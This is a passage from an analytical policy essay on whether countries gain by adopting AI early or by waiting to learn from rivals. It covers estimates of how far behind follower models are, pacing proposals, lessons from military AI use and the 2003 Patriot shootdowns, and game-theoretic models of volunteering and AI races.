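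That claim seems too strong. Rivals would have to accept the risk of war and recognise the bid in time, which is hard when the same data centres also serve ordinary customers. The paper's own precedents suggest that rivals may hesitate. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Fear of sabotage alone can still deter a government, but a slowly widening commercial lead is less likely to provoke sabotage than a crash programme is.

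The possibility of sabotage lowers D in two ways for a country strong enough to carry it out. The country's own project might be attacked, which makes going first less attractive, and the country could disrupt a rival's bid, which makes waiting less dangerous. If waiting would add 5 percentage points to the chance of subordination without sabotage, D is 27. If the country could stop half of such bids, D falls to about 15. A small state can't count on this protection, and a sabotage campaign that led to war would raise the shared harm (s).

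### How far behind the followers are

Estimating D for AI requires knowing how long the leader's advantage now lasts. The usual measure is the lag, the time by which a follower's best models trail the leader's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the hacking ability of open models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to compare open and closed models in general. The estimates below overlap, but they compare different things.

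| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Two leading open models, on short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | The better of those models, on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, on outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, across dozens of tests | About 6.5 months |
| Amodei, in WPXI | Chinese and American models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

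AISI's two tests differ because a long attack demands more than a set of short skills. Its main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept up with a stronger American model as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

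Open models are also an imperfect stand-in for China. The leading ones are Chinese, but Anthropic reports that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves, so tests of open models may exaggerate how far China is behind. American companies also withhold models, and the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face breach was more capable than the one on sale, so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead.

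General indexes raise a different problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Qian cites as consistent evidence that China is nowhere close to catching up. The index measures the gap in points, which can be converted to months by finding when American models had the score that Chinese models have now. A six-month gap is therefore a small difference in ability when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast. The same data can be consistent with both Qian's confidence and the American worry about a lead of a few months.

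AISI found that open models' lag in hacking ability narrowed from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 to between 4 and 7, which counts against the lead already compounding. But the open models matched American models released between November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Researchers can measure a lag only after a follower catches up, so the figures don't reflect recent leaps. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

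An adviser could reasonably use six or seven months for general ability, and should allow for a longer lag on the most dangerous skills.

### Having the best model and using it

A country benefits from AI when its companies, hospitals and ministries use it, and a lead in models doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose one country gets each new system six months before another, but its companies take three years to put it to work, while the other country's companies take two. The second country then gets the benefits six months sooner.

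Anthropic counts domestic adoption as a separate front in the competition with China. It warns that China could more than make up for having slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster across its economy and security services. So far the commercial figures favour the United States. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. These figures are only a rough guide to use, because people can download most Chinese models and run them without paying the developer.

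A later model can also be much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI found that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro came out five months later and was about as good at short hacking tasks. A company that can do its work with either has little reason to pay 45 times as much, and a country of such companies loses very little by being five months behind.

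A lag in models is therefore a poor measure of missed benefits, and that part of D is probably small for most civilian uses. It can be larger where having the best model decides the outcome, as when one side finds a software flaw before the other can repair it, though armed forces also take time to adopt what laboratories produce. Most countries could not build a frontier model first. For them, D is mainly what they lose by adopting other countries' models late, and refusing to adopt them would not prevent either superpower from becoming dominant.

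### Spending the lead on caution

A country that is eight months ahead could in principle stop for eight months to take precautions and still not be behind. This is the main reason some people who worry about safety want their own side to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that every month of lead matters for safety because a tight race forces both sides to abandon caution.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He would first place outside evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. By slowing down he means taking the time to make models safe,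 not halting training.

Amodei judges a delay by something like its option value, meaning what we could learn by waiting. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that now matter. Today's models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

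But Amodei also says that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. If the lead is six and a half months, it is too short for the one to two years he wants to gain. This may be why he and Anthropic want to lengthen it. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would match the time he wants.

If followers rely on copying, they will slow down when the leader does, so the budget may last longer than it appears to. A commentary by mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that coordinated pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though it calls this speculation. Suppose a follower that normally makes a month of progress each month makes only half that while the leader stands still. A lead of six and a half months would then last 13 months. Nobody has measured the effect, but the evidence on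 distillation makes some slowdown plausible.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a pause by a company that is level with its rivals may only change who builds the next model. But if every company adopts the same condition, nobody will pause in a close race, which is where safety is likely to suffer most, according to Anthropic's own paper.

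In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its newest model by at least six weeks, although Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work fell short. Six weeks is about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think the delay would be disastrous for the company.

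Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, no one had a clear answer, and she concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), doesn't specify a sufficient lead either. If the required lead keeps growing, a country can keep trying to get further ahead and never slow down.

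Qian attributes the problem more to anxiety than to measurement. Americans who accept that Chinese models are behind point to China's engineers, electricity or data. She finds each of these advantages weaker than it sounds. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still did in 2025. Her evidence makes a sudden Chinese leap seem less likely, but it can't show how large a lead is safe. A cautious official could accept all of it and still fear a breakthrough that no index would show in advance.

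A government can answer Qian's objection by naming a lead in advance, such as nine months on a stated set of tests, and saying what it would do with the time. The figure would be partly arbitrary, as speed limits are. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the American lead is already larger than Amodei allows, especially in the ability to push the frontier forward after reaching it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he does not regard fear of China, on its own, as a strong objection to a pause. With a stated threshold, he and Amodei would at least disagree about something others could check.

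### Evidence that would raise or lower the estimate

Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. If no follower has matched its hacking ability by April 2027, the lag on that skill will be at least a year, which would support Anthropic's view that leads are growing, and D should rise. If a Chinese or open model matches it by the end of 2026, the lag will be about eight months at most, close to the usual range, and the case for a permanent lead will be weaker.

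The followers' speed matters as much as the leader's. METR's finding about Anthropic shows that one leading company has accelerated. A similar study at a Chinese developer would be more useful than a second one at Anthropic, because a follower that gets the same help from AI will keep its lag in months roughly constant. Evidence that a chip shortage prevents followers from getting that help would raise D.

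Tighter American controls would also test how much computing power matters. If chip smuggling and distillation fall sharply and the lag lengthens towards 13 months, computing power matters as much as Anthropic believes. If the lag stays near six months, that would suggest ideas spread through channels that governments can't easily close, and D should fall.

Even a long lead is worth little if the leader cannot turn it into a lasting advantage. Evidence of one would be customers staying with an American supplier after a cheaper rival has matched its models, or a military advantage that survives the rival's next model. If customers switch as soon as they can, the lead is worth only the income earned before they switch, and a D based on permanent subordination is much too high for ordinary commercial AI.

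## Decide what to learn from other countries' military use of AI

Armed forces have the most to fear from a rival's short lead in AI, but they are also the hardest to learn from by watching, because outsiders see mostly what an army chooses to show. Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 per cent for the Lancet, a small drone that dives into its target and explodes. Ruzic (2026) notes in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, that Russian secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how often such weapons fail.

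Lessons from another country's war can also go out of date before an observer uses them, because the enemy adapts. The Comet's cabin would have cracked for anyone who copied it, but a drone that gets through this month may fail next month because the other side has learned to jam it. In Ukraine, jamming, communications, flight paths and warheads change over weeks, according to *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt.

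Worse, the test may be a war against the country that waited. By the late nineteenth century every major power had railways and telegraphs, but only Prussia had organised its army to exploit them, and its opponents learned this when they lost the German Wars of Unification.

### How quickly others can copy

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and later a Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the first user of a technology keeps its advantage longer when the technology spreads slowly. How fast it spreads depends on its cost, whether it has civilian buyers, and how much an army has to reorganise to use it well.

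Civilian demand helps a technology spread. Companies built railways to move goods, so no country could keep a lasting advantage in them. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, and few countries have managed to copy them. AI could follow either pattern. If armies mostly adapt commercial software, firms in many countries will have something similar and rivals can catch up quickly. But an army could keep a substantial lead if it is the first to succeed with a use that has no obvious civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle faster than people can.

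Reorganising takes longer than buying equipment. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield, which changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed, although it understood what a carrier was. Horowitz thinks the leading power is most at risk of failing to reorganise, because it sees the least reason to change.

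By this reasoning, a country can wait for components that commercial firms will sell to everyone, but it should be much more wary of waiting when a technology requires new kinds of units, officers and training.

### The danger of hurrying

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, worries more about haste. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that the real danger for each country is that belief in a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he thought military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, at roughly 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget. But an army that fears falling behind may still skip tests.

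His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The example shows that haste can kill, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry causes the haste, since the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

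Slow bureaucracy offers little protection, because a programme can take many years and still rush the most important stage. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Scharre wants armed forces to work on AI, but to test it thoroughly and tell rivals about the testing, so that they feel less need to cut corners. Horowitz's argument supports this, because a lead that others can quickly copy is a poor reason to skip a test. But Horowitz expects governments to hurry to keep up even when technology spreads fast.

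### What outsiders have seen since 2025

The war in Ukraine supports Horowitz's argument about components. Russian and Ukrainian drones both carry Nvidia's Jetson processors, although Russia has to get them through grey markets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that a Ukrainian firm sells AI guidance modules for $300 a drone. If jamming cuts the radio link, such a module can keep the drone flying towards the target its pilot chose. A think tank estimated in March 2025 that 70 to 80 per cent of drones reached their targets with AI-assisted navigation, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it, though the strikes were still imprecise.

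Countries can copy whole weapons too. SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps fifteen employees, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed attack drone and won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. Less than a year later, its version was flying in combat in the American and Israeli war with Iran. The strongest military power in the world had copied a rival's weapon at low cost. It is less clear that the company could build the drone in large numbers. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and American rules limit the use of the cheap Chinese parts needed to produce drones on that scale.

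The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is harder to learn from. US forces used Maven, a targeting system in development since 2017. According to an official of the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, image-recognition software raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If both figures are right, the software could process almost fifteen times as many targets as US forces hit, so the speed of analysis probably no longer limited the number of strikes.

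Both figures come from the government that was fighting the war, and neither measures how often the software was wrong. Steckler thinks the bombing has achieved little strategically. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, and by August the case was under formal investigation. Steckler reports nothing that ties the strike to AI. A foreign army would want to know whether the software played a part, but it can't find out.

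A country can learn some lessons even from poor data. A Lancet costs at least $30,000, so at the hit rate Russia claims, each hit costs about $39,000. If the true rate were only 10 per cent, a hit would cost $300,000, the same as Ruzic's figure for each target if a $30 million Reaper, a large American drone, destroys a hundred of them. Lancets often hit equipment worth millions, so the case for cheap weapons holds up even if Russia exaggerates a great deal. Russia's claims are much less useful for judging the software that picks the targets, because its apparent reliability could be entirely due to exaggeration.

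Ruzic compares three ways of acquiring military AI. Western governments certify a weapon before using it, and typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Russia fields weapons early and corrects them within weeks, based on what happens in combat. China, he argues, is trying to combine Western technology with Russian speed by drawing on its commercial companies. He treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that no country could reproduce without a comparable threat to its survival.

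His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion that the Russian approach works better in battle. Much of it is Russian claims, and he acknowledges that he inferred his account of China from outside signs. He also cites Replicator, an American scheme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, as a model of speed. Steckler reports that by its deadline in August 2025 the scheme had delivered only hundreds, mostly of a type that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine.

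Scharre's fear also has some support. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent, and in January 2026 it called for an "AI-first" force. Nobody has yet traced an accident to those cuts. Quick fielding can be sensible, though. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to approve new drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that units stop using whatever goes wrong. That approach is reasonable for a cheap drone with a human pilot but dangerous for an air-defence missile.

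### What an observer can copy

Countermeasures are the easiest thing to learn from someone else's war, as long as the observer separates lasting lessons from details that soon go out of date. The frequency that jams a drone this month is useless by next month, but it helps for much longer to know that the enemy will jam radio links and that plywood decoys can fool a camera. Some crews in Ukraine now steer drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block. Ukraine's commanders at first resisted these drones as too low-tech, and Russia gained an early advantage, so even an army at war can be slow to learn.

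Observers also learn how to beat the army they are watching. Ruzic describes two articles in the Chinese army's newspaper, from 2023 and 2025, in which Wang Ronghui explains how to exploit the time Western forces spend on human review of their decisions. These articles are not war plans, but any army that is first to use AI publicly should expect rivals to look for weaknesses to exploit.

Countries can also see how other armies are organised, though this is harder to copy. Ruzic thinks peacetime armies could place engineers with fighting units, build a quick route from civilian product to military trial, and pay contractors for results in combat. Britain is trying something similar. Its minister for defence readiness, Luke Pollard, wants to cut procurement from six years to two, and says that Britain sent Ukraine 100,000 drones in 2025, up from 10,000 the year before. The number of drones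 sent doesn't measure how much Britain's own army learned.

Combat data can also pass from one country to another. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Participants thought China could train its models on Russian data from Ukraine, but they saw little such cooperation at the time.

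### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A country can also learn a lot from other countries' accidents. For example, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard, and then a US Navy F-18.

The Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person tells it to, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which was built to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would be hostile. The Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s, helped to show that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it.

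That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army was pleased with automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, but it had no effect.

In 2003, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the crews should prepare. But the new procedure had left the batteries in automatic mode, so readying a launcher allowed the computer to fire, and it destroyed the F-18.

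The Army could have been so confident beforehand because mistakes were rare compared with the number of flights. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites an official count of nine missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The error rate was higher among aircraft the radars saw, since many flights never came near a Patriot, but a trial of a few hundred flights could easily have shown no mistakes. Yet with so few real missiles to shoot at, two of the Patriots' eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

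A foreign army can learn a lot from this even if it doesn't own Patriots. It should ask what its own system does when the crew does nothing, whether an order has the same effect in every mode, and how many false alarms to expect when many friendly aircraft are flying. It should also test any quick fix as if it were a new system.

But it would have needed an accurate account. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Anyone who read only the board's finding would have concluded that one man had made a mistake. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts a similar case. After the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

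*Machine Failing* traces such accidents to software that contractors design with too little advice from the people who will use it. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software became less precise the longer it ran. Engineers knew of the fault and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it. Another country can copy that correction quickly, but it will take longer to find out how its own soldiers use a machine.

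### What only practice teaches

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Reading about the shootdowns doesn't give a crew that skill, and owning the system or remembering the shootdowns doesn't guarantee it. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

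Training takes time even when the machine is simple. Soldiers in Ukraine say a pilot of a small attack drone needs about three months to become minimally effective, according to Steckler. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. More complex weapons take longer. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and lost aircraft in crashes linked to pilot error during that time.

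Soldiers also have to trust a system before they will use it. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because he was unsure about using it in combat. An order from headquarters to install it would have done little to increase his confidence in it.

Fitting a new system in with the old ones may be the slowest part of adopting it. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army kept the pairing until 2025, partly because junior officers had no good way to report that it didn't work. The Army was still praising the pairing in its papers in 2024, so a foreign observer reading them would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

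A country can do this slow work while it waits, which can greatly shorten the delay. Suppose it could field a weapon in three years if it started now, but decides to watch a rival for five years first. If it does nothing in the meantime, it will have the weapon in year eight, a delay of five years. If it trains crews and runs trials while it watches, so that only one year of work remains, it will have the weapon in year six, a delay of three years.

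If the chance of war is 2 per cent a year and the extra loss from fighting without the weapon is 300, on the scale of the base example, each year of delay adds an expected loss of 6. The cost of delay (D) is then 30 for the idle country and 18 for the one that practised. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting beats going first only if the chance of a warning (q) is above about 0.68 for the idle country and 0.41 for the one that practised. Armies disclose so little that 0.68 is hard to believe, and even 0.41 is optimistic. The true cost of delay may be higher, since a rival is probably more likely to attack a country it knows is behind.

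### Which uses to try now

An adviser can sort military uses of AI by asking how long the country's forces would need to learn to use a system well once a rival had shown that it worked, and what the worst mistake in a trial would be. If learning would take longer than the warning the country expects before a war, and a mistake in the trial would do little harm, it should start a trial now. If its forces could catch up quickly, it can wait. If learning would be slow and a mistake could kill people or start a war, it should practise now with the weapon disconnected and wait on the rest.

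The table applies this to six uses. The entries are rough judgements, and a country that expects years of warning before a war could change some of them.

| Use | Time to learn | Worst mistake in a trial | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming one type of enemy drone | Weeks, if the equipment is in place | The jammer fails on a test range | Wait and copy |
| Swarms that need no pilot | Unknown, because the technology is immature | A swarm hits the wrong target | Wait |
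| Small drones with AI guidance | Months, and longer to build up production | A drone crashes on a test range | Try now |
| Sorting surveillance video | Months or years, because the software needs the country's own labelled images | An analyst has to correct a wrong label | Try now |
| Software that coordinates a battle | Years | A bad plan in an exercise | Try in exercises, wait on live use |
| Air defence that fires unless stopped | Years | The computer shoots down a friendly aircraft | Try with launchers disconnected, wait on automatic firing |

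The launchers have to be physically disconnected, because in 2003 the batteries had theirs on standby and one misunderstood order took them off it. A disconnected system can watch ordinary air traffic for months while the crew records every time it would have fired. It would have to watch about 60,000 flights without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was lower than in 2003. Most countries with busy airports could learn this at home, but few could learn as much from a rival's war.

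## Ask whether the others are waiting too

A rival's test can warn a country only if the rival runs it. In the base example, waiting stops paying once the chance that the rival tests (r) falls below 0.56. In general, the smallest r at which waiting pays is

(1 − p)·D / (p·L·(q − s)).

| Change to the base example | Smallest r at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Delay costs half as much (D = 10) | 0.28 |
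| Some of the harm spreads (s = 0.28) | 0.87 |
| Warnings mostly fail (q = 0.30) | None: even a certain test isn't enough |

### Look at the choice from the rival's side

The best way to estimate r is to apply the same rule to the rival, using the rival's figures. Suppose the rival shares the numbers of the base example but thinks it would lose 50 by delaying. Going first is worth 50 to it and waiting is worth at most 37, so it will test regardless of what it expects others to do. A rival that puts the harm from a flaw at 1,000 expects to lose 10 by going first and probably won't test.

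A reliable tester is therefore a rival that badly wants to be first. Such a rival usually expects a lasting lead, which is also what makes delay damaging for the country that waits.

What a rival has already spent is better evidence of its plans than its speeches. Britain could be almost sure of r in 1858 because France was building an ironclad at Toulon. Without such evidence, the adviser has to allow for the time a rival may take to start. If a rival has a one-in-four chance of going ahead in any year, the chance that it has done so is 44 per cent after two years and 58 per cent after three. The years spent waiting for a test to begin also add to the cost of delay (D).

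Several possible testers are better than one, but perhaps by less than it seems. If three countries each have an independent 30 per cent chance of testing, r is 0.66. If all three are holding back for the same reason, such as a recent accident, r may be little more than 0.3. They may also be holding back because each is watching the other two.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose the numbers in the base example apply to two countries. Each gets 50 by going first. Each gets 64 by waiting if the other tests, but only 32 if the other waits too, because both then adopt late and have learned nothing. Each country would prefer that the other go first, but would rather go first itself than have both wait.

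The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. One volunteer is enough to give everybody a benefit v, and the volunteer alone pays a cost c. A country that tests gets v − c for certain. A country that waits gets v unless everyone else waits as well. If the countries are alike and choose at the same moment without talking, the stable result is that each leaves it to chance, holding back just often enough that the others gain nothing by switching. That happens when the chance that none of the others tests is c/v. With n countries, each then holds back with probability (c/v)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody tests is

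(c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost of testing is a fifth of the benefit, then with two countries, each holds back 20 per cent of the time, and nobody tests in 4 per cent of cases. With five, each holds back 67 per cent of the time, and nobody tests in 13 per cent. Adding countries makes a test less likely because each relies more on the others.

If countries have the same interests and reason the same way, the chance that at least one other country tests is 1 − c/v, however many others there are. In the base example the volunteer gives up 14 (64 less 50) and the test is worth 32 to a follower (64 less 32), so c/v is 0.44 and r is 0.56, exactly the break-even value. Waiting then has no advantage on average, and the chance that nobody tests is 19 per cent with two countries and 36 per cent with five. A government that expects to gain by waiting must therefore be able to say how its rival differs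 from it.

The dilemma has other stable outcomes, in which one country always tests and the other always waits. Real governments can reach them, because they can see each other's programmes and change their minds. But if each takes a year to conclude that the other won't test, both lose that year.

### Waiting for the neighbour's oil well

Economists study the slower version of this problem as strategic experimentation. In Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), several players repeatedly divide their time between an option with a known return and a risky one with an unknown return, and they all see one another's results. A player that tries the risky option pays for the trial alone, while the others learn as much from it as it does, so the group experiments too little. Suppose a trial costs 10 and the information is worth 6 to each of two countries. Neither will run the trial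 alone, although the information is worth 12 to them together.

But Bolton and Harris also found that a good result from one player's trial makes the others more willing to experiment later, and the first player then learns from their trials. If a waiting country runs a small public trial and it goes well, its rival may run a larger one sooner than if the country had done nothing.

In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Charles Hodgson measured this kind of waiting among North Sea oil companies. The British government licenses the seabed in blocks to competing companies. Oil deposits tend to lie near each other, so one company's exploration well helps show what lies under its neighbours' blocks. Each company can drill at its own expense or wait to see what its neighbours find.

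Hodgson used drilling records to estimate a model of how companies weigh those choices, then simulated what they would have done under other conditions. Without the incentive to free-ride, exploration would have come about a year earlier and the industry's surplus would have been 31 per cent higher. If information had flowed perfectly between companies, it would have been 38 per cent higher. These figures depend on how well the model describes the companies. A dry well is also a much smaller loss than a technology that does serious harm.

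The study also shows a trade-off that a waiting country is likely to face. Keeping well data secret for longer makes companies drill sooner, because they can't rely on their neighbours' results, but each then learns less from the others. So disclosure can raise the chance of a warning (q) but lower r. In the base example, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth 4 if the rival still tests. But if the rival is less willing to test because others will copy its results, and r falls to 0.8, the country ends up about 3 worse off than before.

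### Why AI has too many testers

Few people worry that nobody will build the next AI model. Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged his AI staff to work 60-hour weeks.

The volunteer's dilemma disappears when volunteering benefits the volunteer. A developer that releases a new model earns money from it and attracts researchers and investors, so c is below zero. Some of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people, which lowers c further. Fear that a rival will gain a lasting lead is another reason to release first. For commercial AI in general, an adviser can put r close to 1.

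For a particular use, r can be much lower. Many countries may be building chatbots while none has tried AI in, say, air traffic control. The number of developers is also a poor guide to how many of them run the tests that would expose a flaw.

If nobody free-rides on the building of models, people who complain of free-riding in AI must mean something else. They might mean that a developer relies on others' safety research, learns from accidents that others disclose while hiding its own, or presses ahead while others hold back. These problems differ in how many developers need to contribute. One volunteer is enough for a test, while every contribution to safety research or disclosure helps. Restraint can fail because of a single exception. If five developers are each 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently, the chance that all of them do is 59 per cent. Whether developers behave this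 way depends partly on how they respond to one another, which economists and political scientists have tried to capture in models of a race.

### Models of a race

These models are most useful for estimating r, because they concern when a competitor goes ahead. They are less useful for deciding whether to wait for a warning, because in all those described below, a disaster strikes every player, so harm is fully shared (s = 1), and no player learns how to avoid a disaster by watching somebody else's.

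This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins, and then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its caution. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers defeat as bad as disaster.

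When two teams' capabilities are public, the leader's caution can be at most its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If the leader were more cautious, the follower would do better by cutting corners to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader's caution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is halved, the chance falls to 60 per cent. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that additional teams can increase the danger, as can better information about everyone's capabilities. A large lead or mild enmity removes most of the risk. Different assumptions might do the same, since no team in the model can think disaster worse than losing to its worst enemy, and no team can refuse to race.

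*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe from the Centre for the Governance of AI, drops the first of those limits and lets players wait. Two states gain knowledge randomly and independently over time. In each period, each state can hold back, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and defeat lowers the loser's payoff by less than 1.

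When enmity is moderate, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance, the follower doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly close, the follower cuts corners, and the race becomes safer once it catches up. A country should therefore expect a hostile rival just behind it to test early and carelessly, and a friendly or distant one to wait.

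Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, each use of the most powerful version carries some chance of disaster. Both states can settle on not using that version if the chance is above about 20 per cent, but both use it whenever they can if the chance is below about 17 per cent. Cutting the chance from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore raise the total risk, though further cuts bring it down again. The example describes the safest of the stable outcomes, which real rivals might not reach.

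People who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most or all mental work) often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper illustrates this with payoffs of 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also point out that a country can influence what its opponent does, so r depends partly on the actions of the country estimating it.

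In the 2025 RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that one of two identical countries is sure to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates has a less than even chance, x, of being first. Racing is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

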